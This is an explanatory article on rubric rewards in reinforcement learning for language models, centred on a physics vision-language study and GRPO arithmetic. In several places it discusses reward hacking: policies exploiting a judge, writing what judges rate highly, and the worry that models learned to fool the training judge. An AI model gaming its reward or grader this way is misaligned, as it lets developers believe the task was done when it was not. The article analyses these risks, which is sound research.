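# Rubric rewards in reinforcement learning: their effects on reasoning quality and answer accuracy

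## What a rubric reward is and how it trains a model

A rubric reward is a score for a language model's response, computed from several explicit criteria. For a physics problem, the criteria might be a correct final answer, the right physical principle and the right unit. A training algorithm adjusts the model so that its later responses score higher. For problems with a known answer, it is simpler to score only the final answer. Researchers add other criteria because models often reach right answers through bad reasoning, and better reasoning might also lead to more right answers.

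Results are mixed on whether rubric rewards improve answer accuracy as well as reasoning. Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026), in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, trained models on physics problems with images. In the first version of their study, from April 2026, a rubric reward improved the judged quality of the reasoning but did not consistently improve the accuracy of the answers. Other experiments, in subjects including logic and mathematics, have found gains in both. The experiments used different rewards and measures, so comparing them requires some knowledge of how the training works.

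### Rewards that a program can check

Training a language model starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers fine-tune it on instructions paired with good responses. In both stages the model learns to imitate existing text. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and each full response it produces is called a *completion*.

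The scores can come indirectly from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). In mathematics and programming, a program can do the scoring instead, by comparing the final answer with a known one or running the code against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for this method, which replaces the reward model with a verification function.

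The simplest verifiable reward is an *accuracy reward*, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It takes little compute and is harder to exploit than a neural reward model. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek avoided neural reward models when it trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, because of concerns about reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the task better.

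### GRPO with numbers

Most of the rubric experiments of 2025 and 2026 use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm DeepSeek introduced in 2024. An older method, PPO, trains an extra network to estimate how much reward a completion is likely to earn. GRPO replaces that network's estimate with the average reward of several completions sampled for the same question.

The *advantage* of a completion measures how far its reward lies above or below that average:

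$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of completion $i$, $G$ is the number of completions in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards.

If only one of the four completions in a group has the right answer, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25. The right completion is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. Squaring these distances gives 0.5625 for the right completion and 0.0625 for each wrong one. The squares average 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. Dividing each distance by 0.433 gives an advantage of 1.73 for the right completion and −0.58 for each wrong one. GRPO raises the probability of the tokens in the right completion and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. It also limits how much any one update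 can change these probabilities, and usually adds a penalty for moving far from a reference copy of the model.

*OR Else* (2026) points out that implementations differ slightly in the denominator. Some divide the sum of squares by three instead of four, which would make the advantages 1.5 and −0.5. This changes the size of the step but not its direction.

If three of the four completions had been right, each would get an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one would get −1.73, because GRPO gives the rarer outcome in a group the larger advantage in magnitude. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations keep the divisor slightly above zero.) One remedy is to discard such questions during training.

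This is a serious limitation for a weak policy on hard questions. In the revised version of the physics study, the untrained models answered about 5% of questions correctly, and training used groups of eight completions. If every question were equally hard, all eight completions would be wrong about two-thirds of the time. The true share would be higher because some questions are harder than others. With a strict right-or-wrong reward, most of the computation would go into groups that produce no update.

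### Right answers from wrong derivations

GRPO computes one advantage for the whole completion and applies it to every token. If a completion reaches the right answer despite a mistake in the third step of its derivation, the algorithm makes that mistake more likely along with the rest of the completion.

*AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from geometry. The question asks how many rhombuses make up a telescopic door 8.0 units wide, when each rhombus has sides of 0.4 and one angle of 60 degrees. One completion reasons that each rhombus spans 0.4 units, divides 8.0 by 0.4, and answers 20. Another also gets 20, then halves it to 10 for no good reason, adds one to get 11, and finally states that the correct number should be 20. An accuracy reward gives both completions a 1 because both end with the answer 20.

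The second completion is a *false positive*, a right answer with an unsound derivation. Other false positives depend more on luck. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions cancelling the 6s in 16/64, which does give 1/4, and a solution that wrongly finds x = −5 when the question only asks for the absolute value of x. *AudioRSI* (2026), which concerns questions about sound recordings, similarly objects that a lucky guess receives the same reward as a careful analysis.

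In an experiment on logic problems, training nearly doubled the share of right answers but hardly changed how often a right answer came with a valid derivation. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward for the right answer and a small one for the right format. On hard test problems, the share of right answers rose from 46.0% to 91.31%. The share of completions with both a right answer and a valid derivation, according to a *judge* (a language model that scores responses), rose from 9.0% to 21.97%. So about 20% of the right answers had a valid derivation before training, and about 24% did afterwards. If the judge was harsh, that could explain why both percentages are low, but not easily why they are so close.

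### Adding criteria

Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to turn a general impression of quality into separate, stated criteria. To train a model on a rubric, the scores on the criteria have to become a single number. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a normalised weighted sum:

$$r = \frac{w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_k c_k}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k}$$

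Each $c_j$ is 1 if the completion meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. If the only criterion is that the final answer is right, and its weight is 1, the formula reduces to the accuracy reward, so RLVR is a special case of training on rubrics.

Suppose a physics rubric gives weight 1.0 to the right answer, 0.7 to the right principle and 0.3 to the right unit. A completion with the right principle and unit but the wrong answer earns (0.7 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.5. The table compares an invented group of four completions under an accuracy reward and under this rubric.

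| Completion | Accuracy reward | Advantage | Rubric reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, principle and unit | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Right answer and unit, wrong principle | 1 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Right unit only | 0 | −1.00 | 0.15 | −0.75 |
| Nothing right | 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.13 |

The rubric scores the two right answers differently, as intended, but the false positive still has a positive advantage, so it is not penalized. It would be penalized once the policy improves. In a group where the other three completions meet every criterion, the same false positive would have an advantage of −1.73.

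The rubric also produces a signal where the accuracy reward produces none. Suppose all four answers are wrong, but one completion states the right unit, so the rubric rewards are 0.15, 0, 0, 0. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are 1.73 for that completion and −0.58 for each of the others, the same as an accuracy reward would give if that completion were the only correct one. If the criterion is a real step towards the answer, as finding the right principle may be, this signal guides the policy on questions it cannot yet solve. But the policy also gets better at meeting a criterion that is easy and has little to do with solving the problem, and in that case its answers may not improve.

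### Choices in building the reward

A rubric can be the same for every question or specific to each one. Lilienthal and colleagues use a fixed rubric. In the revised version of their study, the answer has a weight of 0.50, the physical principle 0.15, the step-by-step reasoning 0.15, the unit 0.10 and the required output format 0.08. Gunjal and colleagues have a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each question, working from a reference answer. Jia and colleagues sample several completions from the policy, keep those with the right answer, and have a language model extract the steps those completions share, which gives three or four checkpoints for a typical question.

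A fixed rubric takes little effort to produce and is easy to inspect, but a criterion such as "applies the correct law" leaves the judge to work out which law that is. A problem-specific rubric can name the law, but its criteria can also include errors from the reference answer or habits that the policy's successful completions happen to share.

Either kind of rubric can mix rule checks with judge scores. In the physics study, a simple rule counts the required format tags, and a judge scores everything else. That includes the final answer, because exact matching fails on scientific notation, unit prefixes and rounding. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for answer checkers, describes a checker that rejected "4pi" because it could not match it to "4π". A judge handles such variations but makes other mistakes, which the policy may learn to exploit. Rule checks can also cover reasoning steps. In the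 logic experiments of Chen, Zhou and Zhang, a formal prover (a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises) can check each step if the policy writes the steps in a suitable notation.

Researchers can turn a rubric into a single reward in two ways. Under *explicit aggregation*, each criterion gets its own score and a formula combines them. Under *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole rubric, with labels such as "essential" or "optional", and returns one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two on medical and scientific questions, asking for a rating from 1 to 10 in the implicit version. Explicit aggregation lets researchers see which criterion moved the reward, but someone has to choose the weights, and a poor choice can distort the training. Implicit aggregation avoids that choice, but its score is hard to interpret because researchers cannot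 tell from a 7, for example, whether the answer was right.

The physics reward is one of the explicit ones. The judge receives all the criteria it scores in a single request, but it returns a separate score for each, and a fixed formula combines those scores with the format score.

### Measuring answers and measuring reasoning

*Answer accuracy* is the share of test questions for which the model's final answer is correct, regardless of its reasoning. *Reasoning quality* is how sound the model's written reasoning is, and researchers have not agreed on one way to measure it.

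The most direct method is to have a judge assign a score, for instance 0 for no derivation, 1 for a partial one and 2 for a valid one. If the same judge also supplied the training reward, a higher score may partly reflect that judge's particular preferences. For this reason, Lilienthal and colleagues re-scored every test answer with a model from a different family.

Another method is to count the completions that have both a right answer and a sound derivation. The logic experiment measures "soundness" this way. Mang and colleagues use a similar measure, Verified Pass@N, which credits a problem if at least one of N attempts has both. Such measures can rise because more answers are right, even if the derivations are no better. Dividing by the number of right answers removes this effect.

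Jia and colleagues' "strict accuracy" counts a right answer only if the reasoning leads to it. The door problem's answer of 20 would not count, because the reasoning there leads to 11. Cancelling the 6s would still pass, since that derivation, though invalid, does lead to 1/4.

None of these methods shows whether the policy used its written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting the reasoning short at successive points and checking whether the policy's answer became less likely. They also gave another model the reasoning, with the answer removed, and checked whether it reached the same conclusion with and without the question. After a 3-billion-parameter model was trained with an outcome reward, the first measure had fallen on 19 of 40 tasks and the second on 17. On many tasks,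 the model's answer was in effect fixed before it began to write its reasoning.

### From feedback on steps to rubrics

The idea of rewarding more than the answer predates rubric rewards by a few years. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps, using grade-school word problems. One model trained on its own attempts that reached the right answer, and another imitated solutions written by people. When a reward model picked the best of 96 attempts, the two models got similar shares of final answers wrong, 16.6% and 14.8%. But among solutions with right answers, human raters found a faulty step in 12.4% of the first model's and 4.4% of the second's. The raters disagreed a good deal, so these figures are rough. The starting point also seems to have mattered,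 since a model that first imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers had faulty steps in only 3.7% of such solutions.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved to harder problems and collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps. A reward model trained on these labels was better at picking correct solutions from a large pool than one trained on final answers. On recent science and mathematics exams, the first model picked a correct solution for 72.9% of problems and the second for 63.8%. They did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the result shows that step labels make a better grader, but not how training with that grader would affect the model.

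Labels on this scale are expensive, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text, notes that badly specified process rewards are easier to hack than outcome rewards. Rubrics were a cheaper alternative, since language models can both write the criteria and apply them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), reports that researchers used rubrics mainly to evaluate language models until about 2023, and only later to guide their training. In 2025 researchers used them as rewards in medicine, science, mathematics and questions about images. The physics study followed in April 2026.

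## Physics problems with images: the first experiment

In the April 2026 version of their study, Lilienthal and colleagues trained a small vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) with several rewards. The accuracy reward produced the most accurate single run, though on multiple-choice questions the rubric reward did slightly better on average.

### The problems

The problems came from PhyX, a benchmark of 3,000 physics questions with images. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited graduate students to collect university-level questions for it. They advised the students to prefer questions whose answers were printed separately, such as at the back of the textbook, because models are less likely to have memorised those. PhyX has 550 questions each in mechanics and electromagnetism, 500 each in thermodynamics, optics, and waves and acoustics, and 400 in modern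 physics.

To solve a typical problem, a model has to read a value or a spatial relation from the image, choose the right law and carry out a multi-step calculation. It also has to infer conditions that the text doesn't state, such as that a "smooth surface" has no friction.

Every question has an open-ended and a multiple-choice form. Random guessing gets 25% of the multiple-choice questions right and almost none of the open-ended ones. In the 2025 tests, three groups of physics students scored between 75.6% and 78.9% on open-ended questions. The best model that saw the images, GPT-o4-mini, scored 45.8%, and several open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters scored below 10%. The same open models did far better on the multiple-choice form. Yi-VL-34B, for instance, went from 3.4% to 34.1%. Shen and colleagues concluded that multiple choice lets weak models rely on surface cues.

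They also sorted 96 wrong answers from GPT-4o by cause. The model misread the image in 38 cases, lacked some physics knowledge in 37, misunderstood the text in 13, and made a calculation error in 8. In one of the misread images, it took the wrong voltage and then calculated with it. A small model may make these errors in different proportions, but the list is useful for judging a rubric because a criterion can only help with the errors it detects.

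### The model and the rewards

The model was Granite Vision 3.3, which has about 2 billion parameters. According to IBM's *Granite Vision*, the company designed this family of models for business document tasks, such as extracting data from tables and charts. University physics is very different from those tasks. The model card on Replicate's *granite-vision-3.3-2b* (2025) lists a score of 0.91 on DocVQA, a test of reading documents, but only 0.37 on MMMU, which has questions from many academic subjects.

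Lilienthal and colleagues trained the model with GRPO and compared accuracy, rubric, format and attention rewards. The format reward depended only on whether the model put the parts of its response between the required tags. The attention reward was higher when the model's attention (the weights it gives different parts of its input) fell on the drawn parts of the image rather than the blank background. It required no labels or judge.

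The prompt for the rubric runs required the model to tag its reasoning, answer, unit and physical principle. The prompt given in the appendix for the other runs required only the reasoning and the answer. If the runs used these prompts, the rubric runs differed from the accuracy runs in their instructions as well as their reward. Having to name a principle could itself change how a model reasons, and the experiment has no run that separates this effect from that of the reward.

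### The rubric

On open-ended questions, the rubric reward before the length penalty was

$$r = m \times (0.50\,a + 0.15\,p + 0.10\,u + 0.15\,d + 0.10\,f)$$

Here $a$ is the score for the answer, $p$ for the principle, $u$ for the unit, $d$ for the derivation and $f$ for the format. Each lies between 0 and 1, and a partly correct answer gets 0.5. The multiplier $m$ is 0.6 if the response contains no reasoning and 1 otherwise. The table gives the reward for five possible completions, all with the right format.

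| Completion | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all other criteria met | 0.50 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Right answer, principle and unit, no reasoning | 0.6 × (0.50 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.10) | 0.51 |
| Wrong answer, all other criteria met | 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Half-credited answer, right principle and unit, no reasoning | 0.6 × (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.10) | 0.36 |
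| Right answer, wrong principle and unit, no reasoning | 0.6 × (0.50 + 0.10) | 0.36 |

The multiplier makes reasoning much more important than its weight of 0.15 suggests. Adding a valid derivation to an otherwise perfect response raises the reward from 0.51 to 1.00, almost as much as the 0.50 that a right answer adds when everything else is in place. Most of the gain comes from having some reasoning at all. A derivation that earns half credit already brings the reward to 0.925, so making it fully valid adds only 0.075. The reward therefore gives a strong incentive to write a derivation but only a weak incentive to get every step right.

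A wrong answer can also score higher than a right one. The completion in the third row has a wrong answer and gets 0.50, while the one in the last row has a right answer and gets 0.36. This is defensible if the derivation is sound and the model slipped at the end, since a teacher would give partial credit too. It is less defensible if the model misread the image. A model that takes the wrong voltage from a picture can still name the right law, apply it correctly and state the answer in volts. The rubric checks what the model read from the image only indirectly, through the answer, and a judge that sees only text may not notice the mistake.

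The other criteria are also an easier source of reward for a weak model. Suppose a model gets 2% of its answers right. Doubling that to 4% would raise its average reward by 0.01 through the answer term (0.50 × 0.02). Stating the right unit in 60% of responses instead of 50% would add the same amount (0.10 × 0.10). The second improvement is probably much easier to learn, because the question often makes it obvious whether the answer is a length or a force.

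The length penalty probably had little effect. In the revised version of the study, the penalty is the response's length divided by 4,000, capped at 0.05, so it stops growing at a length of 200. If the first version used the same formula, nearly every response with a written derivation lost the full 0.05. Subtracting the same amount from every response in a group does not change their advantages.

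Multiple-choice questions had separate rules. The rule for the principle gave credit if the principle the model named shared at least two words with the problem's label. The labels are the names of PhyX subfields, and some are a single word, such as "Kinematics", "Electrostatics" or "Relativity". One-word labels cover about 929 of the 3,000 problems (31%). If the researchers applied the rule as printed, the model could not earn the principle credit on any of these problems.

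The two-word labels have a related problem, because they name a topic rather than a law. On a problem labelled "Geometrical Optics", a model gets full credit for writing "geometrical optics" but none for correctly naming Snell's law. On problems with one-word labels, the criterion at least did not push the model in a wrong direction, since every completion in a group got the same zero and the criterion had no effect. The multiple-choice results are therefore a poor test of whether rewarding the right principle helps.

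### Answer accuracy

Lilienthal and colleagues reported accuracy in two tables, one for the best single run with each reward and one for the average of the top five runs.

| Runs | Reward | Open-ended | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single run | Accuracy | 0.027 | 0.460 |
| Best single run | Rubric | 0.018 | 0.440 |
| Mean of top five | Accuracy | 0.023 | 0.390 |
| Mean of top five | Rubric | 0.023 | 0.417 |

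In the best single runs, the accuracy reward produced higher accuracy than the rubric reward on both open-ended and multiple-choice questions. On average, the two rewards tied on open-ended questions, and the rubric reward did better on multiple choice. These mixed results are the basis for the claim that the rubric did not consistently improve accuracy, but they also don't show that it made accuracy worse.

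The differences between single runs are small enough to be due to chance. The test set was the benchmark's "testmini" subset of 1,000 problems, so 0.027 and 0.018 correspond to about 27 and 18 correct answers. If the two models were equally good and their results independent, a gap of nine or more would appear about one time in six, and a gap at least as large as the multiple-choice gap of 20 answers would appear more than one time in three.

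Grading errors add to the uncertainty. Shen and colleagues checked DeepSeek-V3 as a judge of open-ended PhyX answers and found that it graded more than 99% of 200 examples correctly. That is accurate enough to compare a model that scores 30% with one that scores 45%. But a judge that is wrong on 1% of answers misgrades about ten in a thousand, which is more than the gap between the two best runs.

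The tables are also inconsistent. The best rubric run scored 0.018 on open-ended questions, but the top five averaged 0.023, and an average cannot exceed the highest score in it. Either the researchers chose the "best" run by a measure other than open-ended accuracy, or they scored the two tables differently. In the text, they report an 11.8% decrease in accuracy with the rubric reward, which does not follow from the open-ended figures in either table. Going from 0.027 to 0.018 is a decrease of a third, and the two averages are the same.

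The multiple-choice scores call for a different kind of caution. A model that could solve 2.3% of the problems and guessed the rest would get about 27% of the multiple-choice questions right. The trained models did better, at between 39% and 46%, but they could produce very few of these answers without seeing the options. Many of their right choices must have come from ruling out implausible options, surface cues or luck.

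### Were the test problems in the training data?

The first version lists 3,000 training problems, and the number in each area of physics matches the number in the full PhyX benchmark. Shen and colleagues drew the 1,000 testmini problems from that benchmark. If the counts describe the problems that Lilienthal and colleagues trained on, the training data included the entire test set.

This is an inference from the counts. The researchers may instead have trained on the other 2,000 problems and printed the statistics of the full benchmark by mistake. In the revised version, they describe separate training and test sets, with new statistics that "replace the earlier statistics", which fits either explanation.

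Any overlap between the training and test questions would most affect comparisons between trained and untrained models, because a trained model could have memorised some answers. It would affect comparisons between rewards less, because all the runs would have had the same advantage. It could still favour the accuracy reward on multiple-choice questions, where a model can earn the full reward by remembering the right option. On open-ended questions, the models scored only 2% to 3%, so memorisation can't have supplied many correct answers.

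### The evidence for better reasoning

Two kinds of scores rose during training, which supports the claim that the rubric improved the reasoning. One was the scores on the separate rubric components. The other was a judge's ratings of the reasoning in completions logged during training. The ratings had an R² of 0.617, meaning that a fitted trend accounts for about 62% of their variation. This indicates a fairly regular rise, but the rise could still be small, since even a tiny improvement can have a high R² if it is steady.

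Third, the derivations of the model trained with the accuracy reward increasingly failed to support its answers as training went on. This is plausible, since an accuracy reward depends only on the answer, and it fits what Yu and colleagues found on text-only tasks.

All of this evidence comes from training logs scored by a judge. On open-ended questions, the rubric reward already included a judge's score for the derivation, so the ratings may have risen partly because the policy learned to write what judges rate highly. Lilienthal and colleagues would have had stronger evidence if people or an unrelated judge had rated both models' answers to test problems, generated under the same prompt.

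The low accuracy also affects what "better reasoning" can mean here. About 98% of the answers to open-ended test questions were wrong. If accuracy in training was similar, most of the derivations that the judge rated led to a wrong answer and so contained an error, even if it was only a number misread from the image. The ratings may well reflect real progress, such as choosing the relevant law more often or setting out the steps in order. But they mostly describe better attempts at problems the model could not solve, rather than an increase in the share of right answers that had sound derivations.

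The finding about the accuracy-trained model is the more convincing half of the comparison. That model's reward did not include the derivation, so the finding is less open to the objection that training optimised the score. It suggests that training on answers alone can make a derivation a worse guide to how the model reached its answer, which matters to anyone who checks answers by reading the working.

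### Why accuracy did not follow

Lilienthal and colleagues suggest that a complex reward makes training a small model unstable. With 2 billion parameters, the model may be unable to improve on five criteria at once, and an update that helps with one may undo progress on another.

The multiple-choice figures do not fit this explanation well. If the best run in each condition was one of the top five, the other four averaged about 0.373 with the accuracy reward and about 0.411 with the rubric reward. So the accuracy reward produced the best run but also the larger drop from the best run to the rest, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the rubric had made training unstable. This evidence is weak because it rests on a few selected runs, and the open-ended figures show that the best run may not have been among the five.

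Another explanation is that right answers were too rare to guide training. If a model gets 2.3% of its answers right and all questions are equally hard, a group of eight completions contains no right answer 83% of the time. In those groups the rubric mostly rewards the other criteria, and the component scores show that the policy did improve on them. But learning to give correct units or a complete set of tags does little to help a model find the answer.

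Even when a group contains right answers, the extra criteria reduce the penalty for wrong answers that meet them. Take a group of eight in which four completions meet every criterion, one has a wrong answer but meets all the other criteria, and three meet none. An accuracy reward gives the fifth completion an advantage of −1.00. Under the physics rubric, its reward of 0.50 is close to the group's average of 0.56, so its advantage is only −0.13. Some researchers try to control such effects by normalising each reward separately before adding them.

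*Physics-R1* (2026), a study of training on olympiad physics, has a similar example with a different reward. The reward is the sum of five components, including one for the answer and one for the format, capped at 1. In the example, a wrong completion in the right format has an advantage of −0.55, compared with −1.00 under a reward that only checks the answer. The right completions in the example all reach the cap, so the additional components do not give a higher reward to right answers with better physics.

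The two rewards in that study nevertheless gave about equal results on PhyX. Wizwand's leaderboard *Multiple-Choice Question Answering on PhyX 1k (test)* (2026) lists 78.3% for the five-part reward and an average of 77.8% over three runs for the answer-only reward. The starting model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 73.7%. The five-part reward did no visible harm to this larger model, as Lilienthal and colleagues' explanation would predict. But the model answered most of the questions correctly before training, so right answers were not rare, and the other explanation predicts the same result. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires knowing how much each criterion contributed to the updates during training. The revised version of the physics study analyzes this for two other models.

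## The physics experiment repeated on two other models

In the October 2026 revision of their study, Lilienthal and colleagues repeated the open-ended part of the experiment with two other models. The rubric reward did not produce more accurate answers than the accuracy reward on either model. The judge's score for reasoning rose during training on one model and fell on the other. They also analyzed which criteria drove the updates, which helps to explain why the answers did not improve.

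### What changed

The repeated experiment used two new models, Gemma 4 E2B and Molmo2-O 7B, and a different design. Gemma 4 E2B has 2.3 billion effective parameters out of 5 billion in total, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). It also has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Molmo2-O 7B belongs to a family of open models for images and video that *Molmo2* (2026) introduced.

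| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Open-ended and multiple choice | Open-ended only |
| Training problems | 3,000 listed per format | 2,016 |
| PhyX test problems | 1,000 | 984, separate from the training problems |
| Longest completion | 512 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Judge for test answers | GPT-oss 120B, also used in training | Claude Haiku 5.5, never used in training |
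| Reported accuracy | Best run, and mean of the top five | Mean of the top three |

The separate test set removes the worry that the models had seen the test problems in training. The longer limit may matter just as much, since a 512-token limit can cut off a model's derivation before it states an answer.

Grading with a new judge, Haiku, tests whether the models had learned to fool the old one, GPT-oss. If they had, GPT-oss should mark more answers right than Haiku. It marked slightly fewer right on PhyX (7.5% against 7.9%) but more on questions from another benchmark, MMMU (16.1% against 14.0%). Overall, the two judges agreed on 97.7% of 91,930 test responses, so there is little sign of large-scale cheating.

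However, rubric training applies a stricter standard of correctness than the test does. Haiku, the test judge, compares only the final answer with the reference, accepts numbers within about 2%, and is instructed to ignore the derivation. The rubric judge is instructed to withhold full credit for a right answer if the reasoning is wrong.

### Answer accuracy

On the 984 PhyX test problems, Gemma scored 18.3% after training with the accuracy reward and 17.8% with the rubric reward, a difference of about five problems. The two judges disagreed on 1.5% of PhyX responses, three times that difference, so the rewards are best treated as tied on this model.

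Molmo scored 8.5% with the accuracy reward and 4.9% with the rubric reward. The standard deviation among the rubric runs was 4.3 percentage points, almost as large as their mean. With only three runs and this much variation, the 3.6-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Judging by the spread of the scores, the rubric reward probably produced two working Molmo models, a little less accurate than those trained on answers alone, and one that failed completely. When one of three runs scores zero and the other two have equal scores, the standard deviation is always 0.87 times the mean, and nearly every column of the Molmo rubric results has about this ratio. For example, one score of zero and two of about 7.4% would give a mean of 4.9% and a standard deviation of 4.3 points.

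The true failure rate may be higher. Lilienthal and colleagues logged six rubric runs on Molmo, and their table averages the top three. If they ranked the runs by accuracy and the third-best scored zero, the three below it also scored zero, and four of the six runs failed. For someone planning to train one model with this reward, the failure rate would matter more than the average of the best three.

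The test judge grades only the text between the answer tags, so a model that stops producing those tags scores zero even if it is as good at physics as before. As in the first version of the experiment, the rubric runs used a more demanding prompt. For Molmo, it required four tagged blocks in a fixed order, with nothing before or after them. The prompt may therefore have contributed as much to the failure as the reward did.

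Different instructions also distort the comparison with the untrained models, which answered about 5% of the questions correctly. Their prompt told them to give only the final answer, with no explanation or reasoning. Some of Gemma's rise from about 5% to about 18% must therefore come from letting the model reason at all, rather than from training. Google DeepMind's scores for the same model with thinking switched on, such as 52.4% on the visual mathematics benchmark MATH-Vision, suggest that 5% greatly understates its ability. In the training logs, Gemma's correctly formatted completions already averaged 0.26 for correctness near the start of the rubric runs. That average includes half credit and leaves out badly formatted completions, so it is not directly comparable with test accuracy, but the difference is too large to ignore. The comparison between the two rewards avoids this problem,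 since both prompts ask for reasoning.

Lilienthal and colleagues also tested the models, without further training, on physics questions from two other benchmarks, 424 from MMMU and 177 from SciBench (one passage gives the SciBench number as 61). Across all the runs that Haiku graded, accuracy averaged 14.0% on MMMU, 11.5% on SciBench and 7.9% on PhyX. PhyX therefore seems to have been the hardest of the three sets, but we can't tell from these averages which reward transfers better, because they mix the different rewards.

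### The scores for reasoning

On Molmo, the scores for the secondary criteria rose during training, from 0.80 to 0.90 for principle, from 0.70 to 0.86 for units, and from 0.38 to 0.50 for reasoning. Correctness stayed near 0.06. In the first version, too, the model improved on everything the rubric rewarded except the answer.

Gemma was trained to write better derivations, but its reasoning score from the judge used in training fell from 0.60 to 0.55. Its correctness fell from 0.26 to 0.14.

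Part of this fall may be an artefact, because the component scores cover only completions in the required format. If Gemma at first kept to the format mainly on easy problems, the early scores would be inflated, and they would drop as it learned to use the format on hard problems too. The plots leave out steps where fewer than half of the completions had the right format. If exactly half had it at the start and all had it at the end, correctness would have gone from 0.13 to 0.14, counting badly formatted completions as wrong. So the changing mix of problems could account for the whole fall, but it could hardly be hiding a real improvement.

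The rubric's weak incentive to perfect a derivation may also have contributed. A fall of 0.05 in the average reasoning score lowers the reward by less than 0.01, and a small gain in formatting or units can offset that.

Molmo's scores may have risen partly because the rubric judge's prompt, as printed, omits the question and the image. It contains the reference answer, its unit, the area of physics and the model's response. The judge has to infer from the response which problem the model was solving, and it may well accept a law that fits a misread picture. That could partly explain why Molmo's principle score was 0.80 from the beginning, while correctness was 0.06.

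As in the first version, the evidence on reasoning comes only from training logs. Grading the trained models' reasoning on the test questions would have been a better test. Each model answered every question five times with its reasoning written out, but Lilienthal and colleagues graded only the answers.

### Which criteria drove the updates

GRPO learns from a group of completions only if their rewards differ. To find out which criteria made them differ, Lilienthal and colleagues reconstructed each group of eight from the training logs and recomputed the rewards using only some of the rubric's criteria. The table gives the share of groups in which at least two completions would have received different rewards.

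| Criteria in the reward | Molmo | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 27.8% | 39.4% |
| Correctness and unit | 54.4% | 57.4% |
| Correctness and principle | 58.4% | 62.6% |
| Correctness and reasoning | 87.1% | 94.4% |
| Principle, unit and reasoning | 88.2% | 93.5% |
| Full rubric | 88.7% | 95.1% |

The rubric gave the policy something to learn from in nearly every group, as its designers would hope on hard problems. Training went through the 2,016 problems once. On Molmo, correctness alone would have produced updates from about 560 of them, while the full rubric produced updates from about 1,790. But in the roughly 1,230 additional groups, more than two-thirds of those the policy learned from, the completions were all equally correct or incorrect and differed only on other criteria. On Gemma, that share was 59%.

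Correctness has half of the rubric's total weight, but removing it would have changed the direction of the policy update surprisingly little, at least on these completions. A reward made up of only principle, unit and reasoning has a signal in almost as many groups as the full rubric, and its advantages correlate with the full rubric's at 0.93 on Molmo and 0.92 on Gemma.

The advantages computed from correctness alone also correlate strongly with those from the full rubric, at 0.89 on Molmo and 0.94 on Gemma. These correlations overstate the agreement because they can only describe the groups in which correctness varied. In the other 72% of Molmo's groups, correctness alone gives every completion an advantage of zero and so provides no training signal. If those groups were included, Molmo's correlation could not exceed about 0.56.

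A large weight can have so little influence because GRPO works with differences within a group. A criterion's influence depends on how much of the variance in the group's rewards comes from it. If all eight answers are wrong, correctness accounts for none of that variance.

### When every answer is wrong

Suppose all eight completions in a group have wrong answers. Four have the right principle and unit and earn 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. The other four have only the right unit and earn 0.10. All eight have the same format and equally good reasoning, so we can leave those terms out. The average reward is 0.175. Each reward is 0.075 from the average, so the standard deviation is also 0.075, and the advantages are +1 for the first four completions and −1 for the other four.

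In a group with four right and four wrong answers under an accuracy reward, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. The push towards naming the right principle in the first group is therefore as strong as the push towards getting the right answer in this one. The rubric makes a right answer worth more than three times as much as a right principle, but this ratio has no effect in a group without right answers, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. The advantages would be the same even if the principle had a weight of 0.01.

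The judge's mistakes are amplified in the same way. If all eight completions deserve 0.10 but the judge wrongly credits one with the right principle, that completion gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. Under an accuracy reward, the only right answer in a group of eight would get the same advantage.

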